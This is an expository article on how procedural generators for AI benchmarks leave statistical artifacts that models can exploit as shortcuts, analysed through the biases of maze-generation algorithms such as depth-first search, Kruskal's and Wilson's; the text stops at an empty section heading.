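# Shortcut learning from the statistical artifacts of procedural generators

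## Procedural generators and shortcut learning

Many of the problems researchers use to train and test AI systems come from procedural generators, which are programs that turn random numbers into mazes, game levels, Sudoku grids or logic questions in any quantity. A model can do well on these problems by learning to solve the task or by picking up regularities in how the program builds them, which is a form of shortcut learning. A score alone rarely shows which happened, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model outside the benchmark.

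### Generators, instances and seeds

An *instance* is one problem, such as a maze, a game level or a question. A *generator* is a program that produces instances from random numbers. The *seed* is the number that fixes the generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same instance. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games in which the seed determines each level's layout, graphics and object positions.

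Generators for language models do the same with text. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 training environments, each with a text template, a generator and a verifier that marks the answer. For sorting, the generator picks a list of numbers, the template adds an instruction to sort it, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of an ordinary sorting program.

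The generator's code, they note, "defines an implicit parameter distribution". It is implicit because nobody writes the probabilities down; they follow from the code. For example, a programmer who picks five different numbers at random also sets a 1 in 120 chance that the list is already sorted, perhaps without realizing it. An evaluator can therefore treat a generator $g$ as a probability distribution $P_g$ over instances. Its *support* is the set of instances that it can produce. Two generators for the same task can have different supports, or the same support with different weights.

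### Why benchmarks use generators

A procedural generator can produce an endless supply of problems, and finding their answers takes almost no work. A Sudoku generator can fill in a complete grid and then blank out cells, which guarantees a solution without any solving, and the verifier only has to check the rules. For integration problems, the program can make up a function, differentiate it, and use the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer.

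Evaluators also use procedural generators because models memorise published tests. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases. Llama3.1-8B, from another developer, did so in 3.8 per cent. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator of random arithmetic expressions to test models on problems that no training corpus contained.

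*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators, makes the usual claim that procedural generation "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. *BeyondBench* (2025), a generated benchmark, counts more than 10<sup>18</sup> possible Tower of Hanoi problems and more than 10<sup>20</sup> Sudokus, but claims protection only against "exact instance memorization". It treats any general strategy a model learns from similar problems as the thing to measure. This leaves out a model that has neither memorised instances nor learned a general strategy, but has learned a habit that suits the particular generator.

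### What held-out seeds measure

The standard precaution is to train on some seeds and test on others. *Held-out seeds* give new instances from the same generator. If $f$ is the model, its accuracy under generator $g$ is

$$A_g(f) = \sum_x P_g(x)\,[f(x)\text{ is correct}],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A test on $n$ fresh seeds estimates this number with a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so 10,000 seeds pin it down to about half a percentage point. More seeds give a better estimate of $A_g(f)$ and of nothing else.

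Another generator $h$ for the same task assigns different probabilities to the instances. The model's accuracy under a generator is the probability that the generator assigns to the set of instances the model answers correctly. The gap between $A_g(f)$ and $A_h(f)$ therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance between the generators, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of instances. When this distance is small, the model's accuracy must be similar under both generators. When their supports do not overlap, the distance is 1, and a model with perfect accuracy under $g$ can have zero accuracy under $h$.

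Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted this limitation in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which covers 55 environments for agents that learn from reward. They observe that when a seed is the only control, the experimenter can choose little besides how many seeds to train on. Training on the full range and testing on held-out seeds checks for little "beyond avoiding memorising". They still recommended this method as the field's default, because researchers had customarily tested agents in the same environment they trained them in. Some benchmark designers state the limitation explicitly. *ABD* (2026), which tests reasoning about small logical worlds, generates its held-out worlds with the same procedure and describes the result as generalisation "under distributional match rather than distribution shift".

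The alternative is a *held-out generator*, a different program for the same task whose output was not used in training. Holding out whole tasks, as Zeng and colleagues did with 50 of their 400 environments, is a demanding test of transfer, but a model's failure at Sudoku doesn't show that it relied on shortcuts when it learned to sort lists.

### A maze whose exit is always on the right

Suppose a program makes square mazes without loops. The start is the centre cell, which has openings on all four sides, and the exit is always a gap in the right-hand outer wall. A model sees the whole maze and must name the first step of the route to the exit. Most routes to an exit on the right begin with a step to the right, so suppose "right" is the correct answer in 70 per cent of the mazes.

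A model that ignores the walls and always answers "right" scores 70 per cent on both the training seeds and held-out seeds, however many the evaluator tries.

Rotating each maze by a random number of quarter-turns preserves its walls, dead ends and route length, but makes each direction correct in a quarter of the mazes. A model that always gives the same answer then drops to 25 per cent accuracy, while a model that traces the corridors is as accurate as before.

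The capability here is finding the route through the open corridors to the exit, wherever the exit is. The exit's fixed side and the resulting surplus of "right" answers are *generator artifacts*, or fingerprints, which are statistical regularities that come from how the program made the instances and not from the task. The *shortcut* is the rule "answer right". An artifact is a property of the data, and it can easily be present without any model having learned a shortcut from it.

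Real models are likely to combine a shortcut with some ability to solve mazes. A model might trace the route correctly in 60 per cent of the mazes and answer "right" in the rest, where that answer is again correct 70 per cent of the time. It would score 88 per cent on held-out seeds and 70 per cent on the turned mazes, so the fixed exit adds 18 points to its score. Real artifacts are also usually harder to spot than a fixed exit. For example, the common maze algorithms differ in the lengths and directions of the corridors they carve, which few people would notice by eye.

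Whether a regularity counts as an artifact depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the model will only work in buildings with exits on the east side, the fixed exit position is part of the task. An evaluator has to define which mazes are valid before calling anything a shortcut.

### Shortcut learning as a general phenomenon

Shortcut learning is much older than generated benchmarks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) brought together cases that had gone by several names and traced the pattern back to animal psychology. In one example, rats in a maze appeared to distinguish colours that their eyes could barely register, until experimenters controlled for smell and found that the rats had been using the odour of the paint.

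They define shortcuts by their behaviour, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They reach this definition by narrowing the set of all possible rules. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also fit new data from the same distribution. Of these, only the intended solution keeps working when the distribution changes, and the others are shortcuts.

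Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have worked equally well for classifying new pictures of the same kind. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects could appear anywhere.

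Held-out seeds test a model on exactly the same distribution it was trained on. The distribution of natural data tends to shift eventually without anyone planning it, as when a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise particular hospitals' X-ray scans was given scans from new hospitals. A generator keeps producing the same distribution, so the shortcut may not fail until someone deliberately changes the program.

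Shortcuts still have no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a recent candidate, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This definition works where the core part is an incomplete summary. It fits generated puzzles badly, because the walls and exit of a maze completely determine the right answer, so nothing else could add information. The shortcut in the maze is attractive because it is easier than tracing the route, and a definition based only on information does not account for that. The behavioural definition fits better because it defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training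 distribution but fails on other valid instances of the task.

### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes "easier" more precise by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the maze, "right" has a predictivity of 0.7 and is about as available as a rule can be, since a network can apply it without looking at the maze. The true route has a predictivity of 1 but requires a long chain of steps.

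To separate a feature's predictivity from the strength of its signal in the input, the experiments used artificial datasets with two features. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the second was no more predictive but had a stronger signal. The experiments then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. When the second feature was amplified 64-fold relative to the core one, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, even when its predictivity was only 0.85. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models.

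They also derived a formula for wide two-layer ReLU networks, under several simplifying approximations. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ rises with predictivity, so a large enough $a$ can make up for a smaller $\mu$. The effect also appeared in photographs. Image classifiers identifying birds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced this excess reliance.

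A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the true label are less separate in practice than in their definitions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation and measured availability, which increased with the correlation.

Endless fresh instances may not prevent shortcut learning, even though a rule that is right 70 per cent of the time leaves plenty of errors for training to correct. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tested a similar case on small transformers, the architecture behind language models. Each input contained five weak features, each easy to compute and right 60 per cent of the time, and one strong feature that was always right. The strong feature was a parity, meaning that the answer depended on whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. When that feature was complex enough, the transformers failed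 to learn it, even when every training batch was new.

This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive. Parity is known to be hard for neural networks, and Paren's transformer failed to learn a 12-bit parity in a shorter run on fresh samples, even with no weak features present. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the easy features. It does show that a model with a fixed training budget can fail to find the rule that always works, even with an unlimited supply of instances.

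The presence of an artifact does not show that a model uses it. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was text from a real document and a language model had written the wrong ones. A classifier that used only surface statistics could tell the two apart slightly better than chance (0.562, where 0.5 is guessing). Xin trained one model on these questions and another on a version that disguised the difference, then tested whether wrong options that kept their original wording would mislead them. The first model lost 2.1 points and the second 2.7, so training on the artifact had not made the model easier to mislead. This null result is weak because each model had only one short training run and scored under 30 per cent on four-option questions, which suggests that neither had learned much. The distinction between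 an artifact that can be detected and one that a model uses is still sound.

### Memorised instances, learned artifacts and harder problems

People often run together three explanations for a misleading or disappointing score.

A model may have memorised its training instances. Cobbe and colleagues trained game agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and the agents became competent at the first several. When the experimenters mixed in random levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. With ordinary random training sets, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training and held-out levels. Testing on held-out seeds is the right way to detect memorisation, and a closed gap is good evidence against it.

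A model that has learned the generator's artifacts shows no such gap. The maze model that always answers "right" hasn't memorized any particular maze, and it does equally well on seeds it wasn't trained on, but its score falls when the exits move.

The problems may also simply have become harder. Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on random arithmetic fell steadily as the number of steps grew. This could happen without a shortcut, since a model with a sound method and a 2 per cent chance of a slip at each step would get about 82 per cent of ten-step problems right and 67 per cent of twenty-step ones. Stojanovski and colleagues reported steep falls between the easy and hard settings of their generators, including 33.8 per cent on graph problems for OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 model, and suggested that models may be applying solution templates. They may be, but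 the falls cannot establish this, because a competent solver with a small error rate would also do worse on harder problems.

In the maze case, an evaluator who enlarged the grid and placed the exit freely at the same time could not tell which change lowered performance. The quarter-turn avoids this problem because it moves the exit without making the route harder or easier.

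## How maze algorithms bias the mazes they make

Rotating a maze moves its exit but keeps the pattern of its corridors, which also reflects the algorithm that made the maze. The solvers in *Performative Thinking* (2025) learned from mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, and those in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) learned from mazes made with depth-first search. Both kinds look like ordinary mazes, but those made with Wilson's algorithm have about three times as many dead ends.

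Both algorithms make *perfect mazes*, which have no loops and no closed-off cells, so exactly one route joins any two cells. The open passages form a *spanning tree* of the grid. Every perfect maze on an $n \times n$ grid has $n^2-1$ open passages and $(n-1)^2$ inner walls, so counting walls can't reveal the algorithm. The algorithms differ in which passages they tend to open together.

### Four ways to carve a perfect maze

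Randomized depth-first search, also called the recursive backtracker, starts in one cell of a fully walled grid. It moves to a random unvisited neighbour, removing the wall between them, and repeats this until it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours. Then it backs up along its path to the last cell that still has one and continues from there. Because it starts a new branch only when it reaches a dead end, it makes long, winding corridors and few junctions.

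Kruskal's algorithm shuffles a list of all the inner walls and goes through it once. It opens a wall only if no route yet joins the cells on either side. Fragments of maze appear all over the grid and gradually merge. The algorithm was originally a method for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects everything with the lowest total weight, where each link's weight is a number assigned to it. Shuffling the list has the same effect as giving every wall a random weight.

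Prim's algorithm grows a single region from one cell, always opening the wall on the region's border with the lowest random weight. Given the same weights, it produces the same maze as Kruskal's algorithm, whichever cell it starts from. Dobrin and Duxbury explain in *Minimum spanning trees on random networks* that only the order of the weights matters. Many maze programs use a simplified version that ignores weights and opens a random border wall at every step. That version spreads evenly outward from its starting cell and makes different mazes. The documentation of Yog, a graph library, uses the name "True Prim's" for a third version, which puts the random weights on cells instead of walls. An evaluator who reads only that a dataset used "Prim's algorithm" therefore doesn't know which distribution its mazes came from.

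Wilson's algorithm starts with one cell as the whole maze. It then walks at random from any cell outside the maze until it reaches the maze. Whenever the walk crosses its own trail, the algorithm erases the resulting loop. It adds the remaining path to the maze and repeats the process until the maze includes every cell.

### The 2×3 grid

A grid of six cells is small enough to work out every probability exactly.

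```
A – B – C
|   |   |
D – E – F
```

A perfect maze has five of the seven possible passages open. If the middle passage B–E is open, one of the other three passages in the left-hand square and one of the other three in the right-hand square must be closed, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 mazes. If B–E is closed, the remaining six passages form a ring, and closing any one of them leaves a single corridor, which gives 6 more mazes, for a total of 15.

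Each of the six ring mazes has two dead ends. Of the nine mazes with B–E open, one has four dead ends, six have three and two have two. In the maze with four, B–E is the only link between the rows, so all the corners are dead ends. The 15 mazes have 38 dead ends in total.

Wilson's algorithm gives each maze a probability of 1/15, for reasons explained below, so its mean is 38/15, or about 2.53 dead ends.

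Kruskal's algorithm leaves B–E closed only if a route already joins B and E when that wall's turn comes. This happens when B–E comes last of the four passages in the left-hand square, or last of the four in the right-hand square. Each has probability 1/4, and both happen together when B–E comes last of all seven, so

$$P(\text{B–E closed}) = \tfrac14+\tfrac14-\tfrac17=\tfrac{5}{14}.$$

The algorithm treats the three outer passages in each square alike. The nine mazes with B–E open therefore split the remaining 9/14 of the probability equally, at 1/14 each, and the six ring mazes split 5/14, at 5/84 each. The nine mazes have 26 dead ends in total and the six have 12, so the mean number of dead ends per maze is 26/14 + 12 × 5/84 = 18/7, or about 2.57.

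Depth-first search from corner A moves first to B or D, with equal probability. From B, it moves to C or E. Moving to C leaves no further choices and produces the corridor A–B–C–F–E–D. If it moves to E, it can visit D or F first, but both orders open the same five passages. If the search moves from A to D, it must continue to E, and from there moving to either B or F produces a single corridor. The four possible mazes each have probability 1/4. Three have two dead ends and one has three, so the mean number of dead ends is 9/4.

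| Algorithm | Mazes it can make | Probability of each | Mean dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 15 | 1/15 | 38/15 ≈ 2.53 |
| Kruskal | 15 | 1/14 (B–E open), 5/84 (B–E closed) | 18/7 ≈ 2.57 |
| Depth-first from A | 4 | 1/4 | 9/4 = 2.25 |

Kruskal's algorithm can make the same 15 mazes as Wilson's, but with slightly different probabilities. The total variation distance between them is 9 × (1/14 − 1/15) = 3/70, so no model's accuracy can differ by more than 4.3 percentage points between the two at this size. Depth-first search from A never makes 11 of the 15 mazes. Its distance from Wilson's algorithm is 11/15, so a model could be correct on every depth-first maze and still fail on 73 per cent of Wilson's.

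Choosing the starting cell at random lets depth-first search make more of the mazes, but still only 14 of the 15. It never makes the maze with four dead ends.

### Why Wilson's algorithm is uniform and Kruskal's is not

Yog's documentation lists the bias of Kruskal's algorithm as "None" and says that it "produces a uniform spanning tree", but the 2×3 grid is a counterexample. The library is based on Jamis Buck's book *Mazes for Programmers*, which more carefully describes the algorithm as "largely unbiased" in its summary, O'Reilly's *Kruskal's (Randomized)*.

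The mistake is easy to make because Kruskal's algorithm treats all walls alike. Seven walls have 5,040 possible orders, all equally likely. Each maze with B–E open results from 360 of those orders, and each ring maze from only 300. If the mazes were equally likely, each would result from 336.

*On the Minimum Spanning Tree Distribution in Grids* (Tapp, 2024) uses an exact formula for these probabilities on any grid. At each step, the algorithm picks with equal probability among the walls it can open without making a loop, so each choice has a probability of one over the number of those walls. Multiplying the probabilities of the choices gives the probability of opening a maze's passages in a particular order, and adding up the products for all possible orders gives the probability of the maze. A maze is more likely when its early passages rule out many other walls, because the algorithm then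 has fewer walls to choose from at later steps.

Kruskal's algorithm tends to make mazes with short detours more likely. Tapp measures detour length with the *average stretch*, which is the length of the route between two neighbouring cells, averaged over all neighbouring pairs. On the 2×3 grid, it is 11/7 for the nine likelier mazes and 13/7 for the ring mazes. Tapp found the same tendency in 200 random mazes on an 8×8 grid, half from each algorithm, but there is no general proof of it. A solver trained on Kruskal mazes would do slightly better in training if it favoured short routes around walls.

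Gallagher and Tapp (2025), in *Balanced Spanning Trees of the 2-by-n Grid*, provide an independent check of the 2×3 figures. They call a tree balanced if removing one passage can split its cells into equal halves. Nine of the 15 mazes are balanced: the six ring mazes and three of the others. The probability of a balanced maze is therefore 9/15 = 0.6 under Wilson's algorithm and 6 × 5/84 + 3/14 = 4/7 under Kruskal's. Both match their values, which they calculated from a counting formula for uniform trees and by going through every order of the walls for Kruskal's algorithm. On the 2×4 grid, balanced mazes are instead slightly more likely under Kruskal's algorithm (0.787) than under Wilson's (0.786), so a small example can prove that a bias exists without showing which way it goes on larger grids.

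One can show that Wilson's algorithm is uniform by choosing a cell as the root and giving every other cell an endless stack of arrows, each pointing to a random neighbour. Whenever some of the top arrows form a loop, removing them exposes the next ones. When no loops are left, the top arrows lead from every cell to the root, so they form a spanning tree. The order of removal doesn't affect the final tree. Wilson's algorithm uses one such order, since each random walk follows the top arrows and discards the loops it runs into.

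The arrows in the discarded loops are independent of the ones that remain. The probability of ending with a particular tree is therefore proportional to the probability of its own arrows, whichever loops were discarded. Each cell except the root has exactly one arrow in the tree, and an arrow in a cell with $d$ neighbours matches the tree with probability $1/d$. The product of these probabilities is the same for every tree. On the 2×3 grid with A as the root, the product is 1/(3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2) = 1/72 for each of the 15 trees.

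The difference between the two algorithms matters on larger grids in one application, drawing random electoral districts. Some programs do this by making a spanning tree of a state's precincts and cutting it. Tapp reports that minimum spanning trees give more compact districts in practice than uniform spanning trees do.

In *How to Generate Perfect Mazes*, Bellot, Cautrès and colleagues (2021) made 1,000 mazes of 40×40 cells with each of 13 algorithms and counted the wall segments that a player can ignore when scanning the maze. The two uniform algorithms, Wilson's and Aldous–Broder, averaged 822.2 and 823.5 such segments, while Kruskal's averaged 844.5. The close agreement between the uniform algorithms suggests that sampling noise doesn't explain Kruskal's higher average.

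### Dead ends, junctions and corridors

About 29.45 per cent of the cells in a large uniform maze are dead ends. *The local limit of the uniform spanning tree on dense graphs* (2017) gives the exact limit as $(1-2/\pi)\cdot 8/\pi^2$ for a grid whose opposite edges are joined. This limit follows from a theorem in Burton and Pemantle's *Local Characteristics, Entropy and Limit Theorems for Spanning Trees and Domino Tilings*, which reduces questions about a uniform tree to questions about a random walk.

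For any set of passages, the theorem gives the probability that all of them are open as the determinant of a small matrix. The entry for passages $e$ and $f$ is the average net number of times that a random walk crosses $f$ if it starts at one end of $e$ and stops at the other. For the four sides of a cell in a very large grid, the entry is 1/2 for a side paired with itself, $a = 1/2 - 1/\pi$ for two sides at right angles, and $b = 2/\pi - 1/2$ for opposite sides. The probability that three particular sides are all closed is the determinant of the identity matrix minus this one:

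$$\det\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -a & -b\\ -a & \tfrac12 & -a\\ -b & -a & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\frac{2}{\pi^2}\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\approx 0.0736.$$

The fourth side must then be open, because the maze has no closed-off cells. Any of the four sides can be the open one, so multiplying by four gives 0.2945. The same method gives 44.7 per cent corridor cells, 22.2 per cent three-way junctions and 3.6 per cent crossroads.

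These shares constrain each other. A perfect maze has one passage fewer than it has cells, and each passage has two ends, so cells have just under two passages on average. Every dead end has to be offset by a junction elsewhere, which gives the identity

$$\text{dead ends} = 2 + \text{three-way junctions} + 2\times\text{crossroads}.$$

An algorithm that makes few dead ends therefore also makes few junctions. Depth-first search leaves only about 10 per cent of cells as dead ends. Buck (2015), in *Mazes for Programmers*, found that it makes far fewer three-way junctions than most other algorithms, and few crossroads. Because crossroads are rare, junctions must also make up nearly 10 per cent of cells, and the remaining cells, about 80 per cent, are corridors.

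If a share $\ell$ of the cells are dead ends and a share $j$ are junctions, the corridors between these cells average about $1/(\ell+j)$ steps, which is 1.8 in a uniform maze and about 5 in a depth-first maze.

A solver in a corridor cell has only one possible next step, unless it turns back. A model that has learned to follow corridors but can't choose between branches will get most of its steps right in a depth-first maze, and far fewer in a uniform one. This matters especially for benchmarks that score each step separately.

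In mazes made by depth-first search, choosing the larger branch at a junction is probably also better than guessing. When the search leaves a junction, it fills everything it can reach before it returns, so the next branch can fill only what is left. One branch is therefore often much larger than the other, and a randomly placed exit is more likely to be in the larger one. A model could learn to prefer the larger branch without tracing either.

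The other algorithms produce many more dead ends. The share is about 30 per cent for Kruskal's and 32 per cent for the simplified version of Prim's. Wrong turnings in these mazes are often short, so a model can do well by looking a few cells ahead and rejecting any branch that closes within that distance. Such a model would do worse on depth-first mazes, where wrong turnings can be much longer.

The confusion over Prim's algorithm also affects these statistics. The version that puts random costs on walls has the same share of dead ends as Kruskal's, since it makes the same mazes. But O'Reilly's *Dead Ends*, another extract from Buck's book, reports about 50 per cent more dead ends for "True Prim's" than for Wilson's, probably because the book's version puts its costs on cells, as Yog's does.

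Wilson's algorithm is equally likely to generate any maze on a given grid, but its mazes still have strong regularities. Most spanning trees of a large grid have similar local statistics, so nearly all large Wilson mazes have about 29 per cent dead ends. The algorithm can generate a large maze with 10 per cent dead ends, but an evaluator could run it for years without seeing one.

### How far the route wanders

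The length of the route between two cells also depends on the algorithm. The table gives typical figures for mazes of 100×100 cells with the start and exit in opposite corners. Without walls, the shortest route would take 198 steps and pass through 2 per cent of the cells. The last column follows from the route's length. Every step away from the exit requires another step back towards it, so a longer route has a larger share of steps in the wrong direction.

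| Algorithm | Dead ends (% of cells) | Cells on the route (%) | Route steps that lead towards the exit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 10 | 19.0 | 55 |
| Wilson | 29 | 4.5 | 72 |
| Kruskal, or Prim with random wall costs | 30 | 4.1 | 74 |
| Prim, simplified | 32 | 2.3 | 93 |

The rule "step towards the exit", which ignores the walls, would predict 93 per cent of the correct steps in the simplified Prim mazes but only slightly more than half in the depth-first mazes. Training therefore strongly favours learning this rule on simplified Prim mazes, and hardly at all on depth-first ones.

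The University of Illinois course notes *Maze Creation* explain why algorithms that build minimum spanning trees favour short solutions. Once a route joins two places, the algorithm will not remove a wall if that would open a second route. A long route needs more passages than a short one, so it is less likely to be finished first. The explanation is sound, but the effect is small on this grid, at 4.1 per cent of cells against 4.5.

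Mathematicians have proved that in uniform mazes, the route between two cells at a straight-line distance $r$ has a typical length proportional to $r^{5/4}$. For minimum spanning trees, the exponent comes from simulation. Dobrin and Duxbury measured 1.22 ± 0.01 on 2,000 grids of 401×401 cells. Sweeney and Middleton (2013), in *Minimal spanning trees at the percolation threshold*, obtained 1.216 ± 0.001 on grids of up to 2048×2048. Their trees covered only part of each grid, and they caution that the exponent for a whole grid might differ, but their result agrees with Dobrin and Duxbury's.

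The exponents are so close that the difference would hardly show in most benchmarks. When the distance grows a hundredfold, the route becomes about 316 times as long in a uniform maze and about 275 times as long in a Kruskal maze. The gap is much wider on networks in which each of $n$ points is linked to every other. The longest route there grows as $n^{1/2}$ in uniform trees and as $n^{1/3}$ in minimum spanning trees (Makowiec, 2025, *Observables of Random Spanning Trees in Random Environment*). With a million points, those powers are 1,000 and 100. Swapping one algorithm for the other when generating graph problems may therefore change route lengths far more than it does on grids.

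Even on grids, uniform mazes and minimum spanning trees differ in large-scale shape in ways that route length doesn't capture. *On the Red-Green-Blue Model* tested where the routes between three corners of a 1024×1024 maze meet, after mapping the square onto a disc in a way that preserves angles and spaces the three corners evenly around the edge. The pattern of meeting points looks the same after a third of a turn in uniform mazes, but not in minimum spanning trees.

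A maze with a longer solution isn't necessarily harder. Bellot and colleagues scored the difficulty of their mazes with a published formula that takes into account the turns in the solution and in the branches off it. Depth-first mazes had the longest solutions but scored 31.7, below Kruskal's at 33.9 and Wilson's at 35.2. Bellot and colleagues describe the depth-first route as almost obvious to follow because the side branches are short. That description depends on the start and exit being at the two ends of the longest route in the maze, where they placed them.

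### The exact signature of depth-first mazes

Averages can only suggest which algorithm made a maze, but every depth-first maze also has the following property. For any two neighbouring cells, with or without a wall between them, one lies on the route from the cell where carving began to the other. In tree terms, one is the *ancestor* of the other. Trees with this property are called Trémaux trees, after a 19th-century French author who described a similar method for solving mazes.

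Suppose the search reaches one of the two neighbours, $u$, before the other, $v$. It cannot back out of $u$ for good while $v$ is unvisited, because it could still carve into $v$. It therefore reaches $v$ after entering $u$ and before leaving $u$ for the last time, so $v$ lies beyond $u$.

Conversely, a depth-first search from a given starting cell can make any perfect maze that has the property with respect to that cell. The algorithm's support is therefore exactly the set of perfect mazes with the property. On the 2×3 grid with A as the starting cell, four of the 15 perfect mazes have it.

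As a visible consequence, two dead ends in a depth-first maze can never be next to each other unless one of them is the starting cell. One of any two neighboring cells must lie on the route from the start to the other, and a dead end that isn't the start can't lie on the route to another cell. So depth-first search can't make the 2×3 maze with four dead ends, in which A is next to D and C is next to F. In a uniform maze, where nearly three cells in ten are dead ends, neighboring dead ends are common.

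The property also supports a shortcut that never fails on depth-first mazes. Suppose a solver starts where the carving began and reaches a cell separated from the exit only by a wall. One of those two cells must lie on the route from the start to the other. The solver has not passed through the exit, so its own cell must be on the route to the exit, and it never needs to back up beyond that cell. In a Wilson or Kruskal maze, the exit may instead be at the end of a different branch, and the solver may have to go all the way back to the start.

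Whether a model can use this shortcut depends on how the benchmark places the start. Testing on held-out seeds would not show whether the model had used it, because every new depth-first maze follows the same rule.

### Mazes with loops

All four algorithms make mazes with exactly one route to the exit. A solver can exploit this by blocking off every dead end, then every new dead end that this creates, until only the route remains. The method works on any perfect maze but fails on mazes with loops, because blocking dead ends never removes a loop. Testing a model on mazes from all four algorithms would not expose this weakness, so the test needs a generator that allows loops.

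The simplest way to get loops is to make a perfect maze and then open some of its remaining walls. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* makes a depth-first maze and opens each remaining wall independently with probability $p$. It calls this *percolation*, a term physicists use for networks whose links are each open or closed at random. Each opened wall adds one independent loop, so a 20×20 maze, which has 361 inner walls, gains about 36 loops when $p = 0.1$. A dead end away from the edge has three walls and remains a dead end only if all three stay closed. At this $p$, the probability of that is $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent.

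The depth-first bias remains after loops are added. Every wall in the original maze separated a cell from one of its ancestors in the search tree, so each new opening only creates a shortcut along a single branch. In a maze that began with Wilson's algorithm, a new opening would often join two separate branches. A model could learn that a loop only lets it skip part of a route it was already on, which is true of every maze from this generator.

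Percolation can also make a maze without a spanning tree, by opening each passage at random with probability $p$. On a large grid, the open passages form many small, separate pieces when $p$ is below 1/2, and one region stretches across the grid when $p$ is above it. The generator then has to discard mazes with no route from the start to the exit. When $p$ is high, most of the grid is open and the shortest route runs almost straight, which again rewards stepping towards the exit.

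The drunkard's walk starts with solid rock instead of a grid of walled cells. A walker takes random steps and clears every cell it enters until it has cleared a set share of the grid. The cleared cells are always connected because they form a single trail, but they make ragged caverns more than corridors. After 400 steps, the walker is typically only about 20 cells from where it began, so the area around the start is usually open and distant corners usually stay solid. A model could do well by heading through the middle of the cavern without checking whether a narrower passage is shorter.

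A small change to this procedure removes the bias. The walker moves on a grid of walled cells, opens a wall only when it enters a cell for the first time, and stops once it has visited every cell. This is the Aldous–Broder algorithm, which generates every perfect maze on the grid with equal probability.

Random-wall methods start with an open room and add walls. In the version in the University of Illinois notes, the program adds a wall in a random place, removes it if it cuts off the routes between the exits, and repeats this a chosen number of times. According to the notes, the resulting mazes are ugly, with open areas and sometimes inaccessible ones. When there are few walls, many routes are equally short, and a model can head for the exit and step around any walls in the way.

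If the program instead keeps every cell reachable and continues until it can't add another wall, it produces a perfect maze with the same distribution as Kruskal's. Dobrin and Duxbury describe the equivalent procedure for weighted links, which removes the links with the highest weights first, skips any whose removal would disconnect the network, and ends with the minimum spanning tree. A program that adds walls to an empty room and one that opens walls in a full grid can therefore give a model the same distribution of mazes, even if they share no code. An evaluator who used one as the held-out generator for the other would only be testing the model on held-out seeds.

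## Measuring a generator's artifacts before testing a model

An evaluator has to measure which kinds of mazes a generator tends to produce, because a shared name doesn't guarantee similar mazes, and programs with no common code can still produce the same ones. Most of this work doesn't require testing a model, and it shows which shortcuts to look for in later experiments.

### Reading the code

Some artifacts, such as a fixed exit or a sentence template that the program uses only when the answer is "no", are easy to find because they take up a single line of the source code. A rejection rule, which discards some instances and tries again, is also easy to find, but its effect is hard to predict.

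Suppose Wilson's algorithm generates mazes on the same 2×3 grid, the route runs from A in the top left corner to C in the top right, and the model must name the first step. "Right" is correct in 10 of the 15 possible mazes. In eight of those 10, the exit is only two steps away, and a designer might reject them as too easy. The remaining seven mazes all have four-step routes, and the correct first step is "down" in five of them. A rule meant only to make the mazes harder therefore lowers the score for always answering "right" from 67 to 29 per cent and raises the score for always answering "down" from 33 to 71 per cent.

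A rule that removes one artifact can leave a related one in place. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) describes a case from logic problems that list facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows. Earlier work had balanced the unprovable problems by how deep a search backwards from the statement had to go. Most of these problems were still shallow when depth was counted forwards from the facts, so a problem that was deep by the forward count was more likely to be provable.

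The code also shows whether the program chooses the answer before it builds the problem. If it does, each answer has its own construction routine, and any difference between the routines is a possible shortcut. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a program that makes unprovable problems by corrupting one axiom in a proof. The program picks that axiom at random from the whole proof, because a model could otherwise learn to check one position. It also invents new random names for every problem, so no word can become a clue.

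### Plotting many instances

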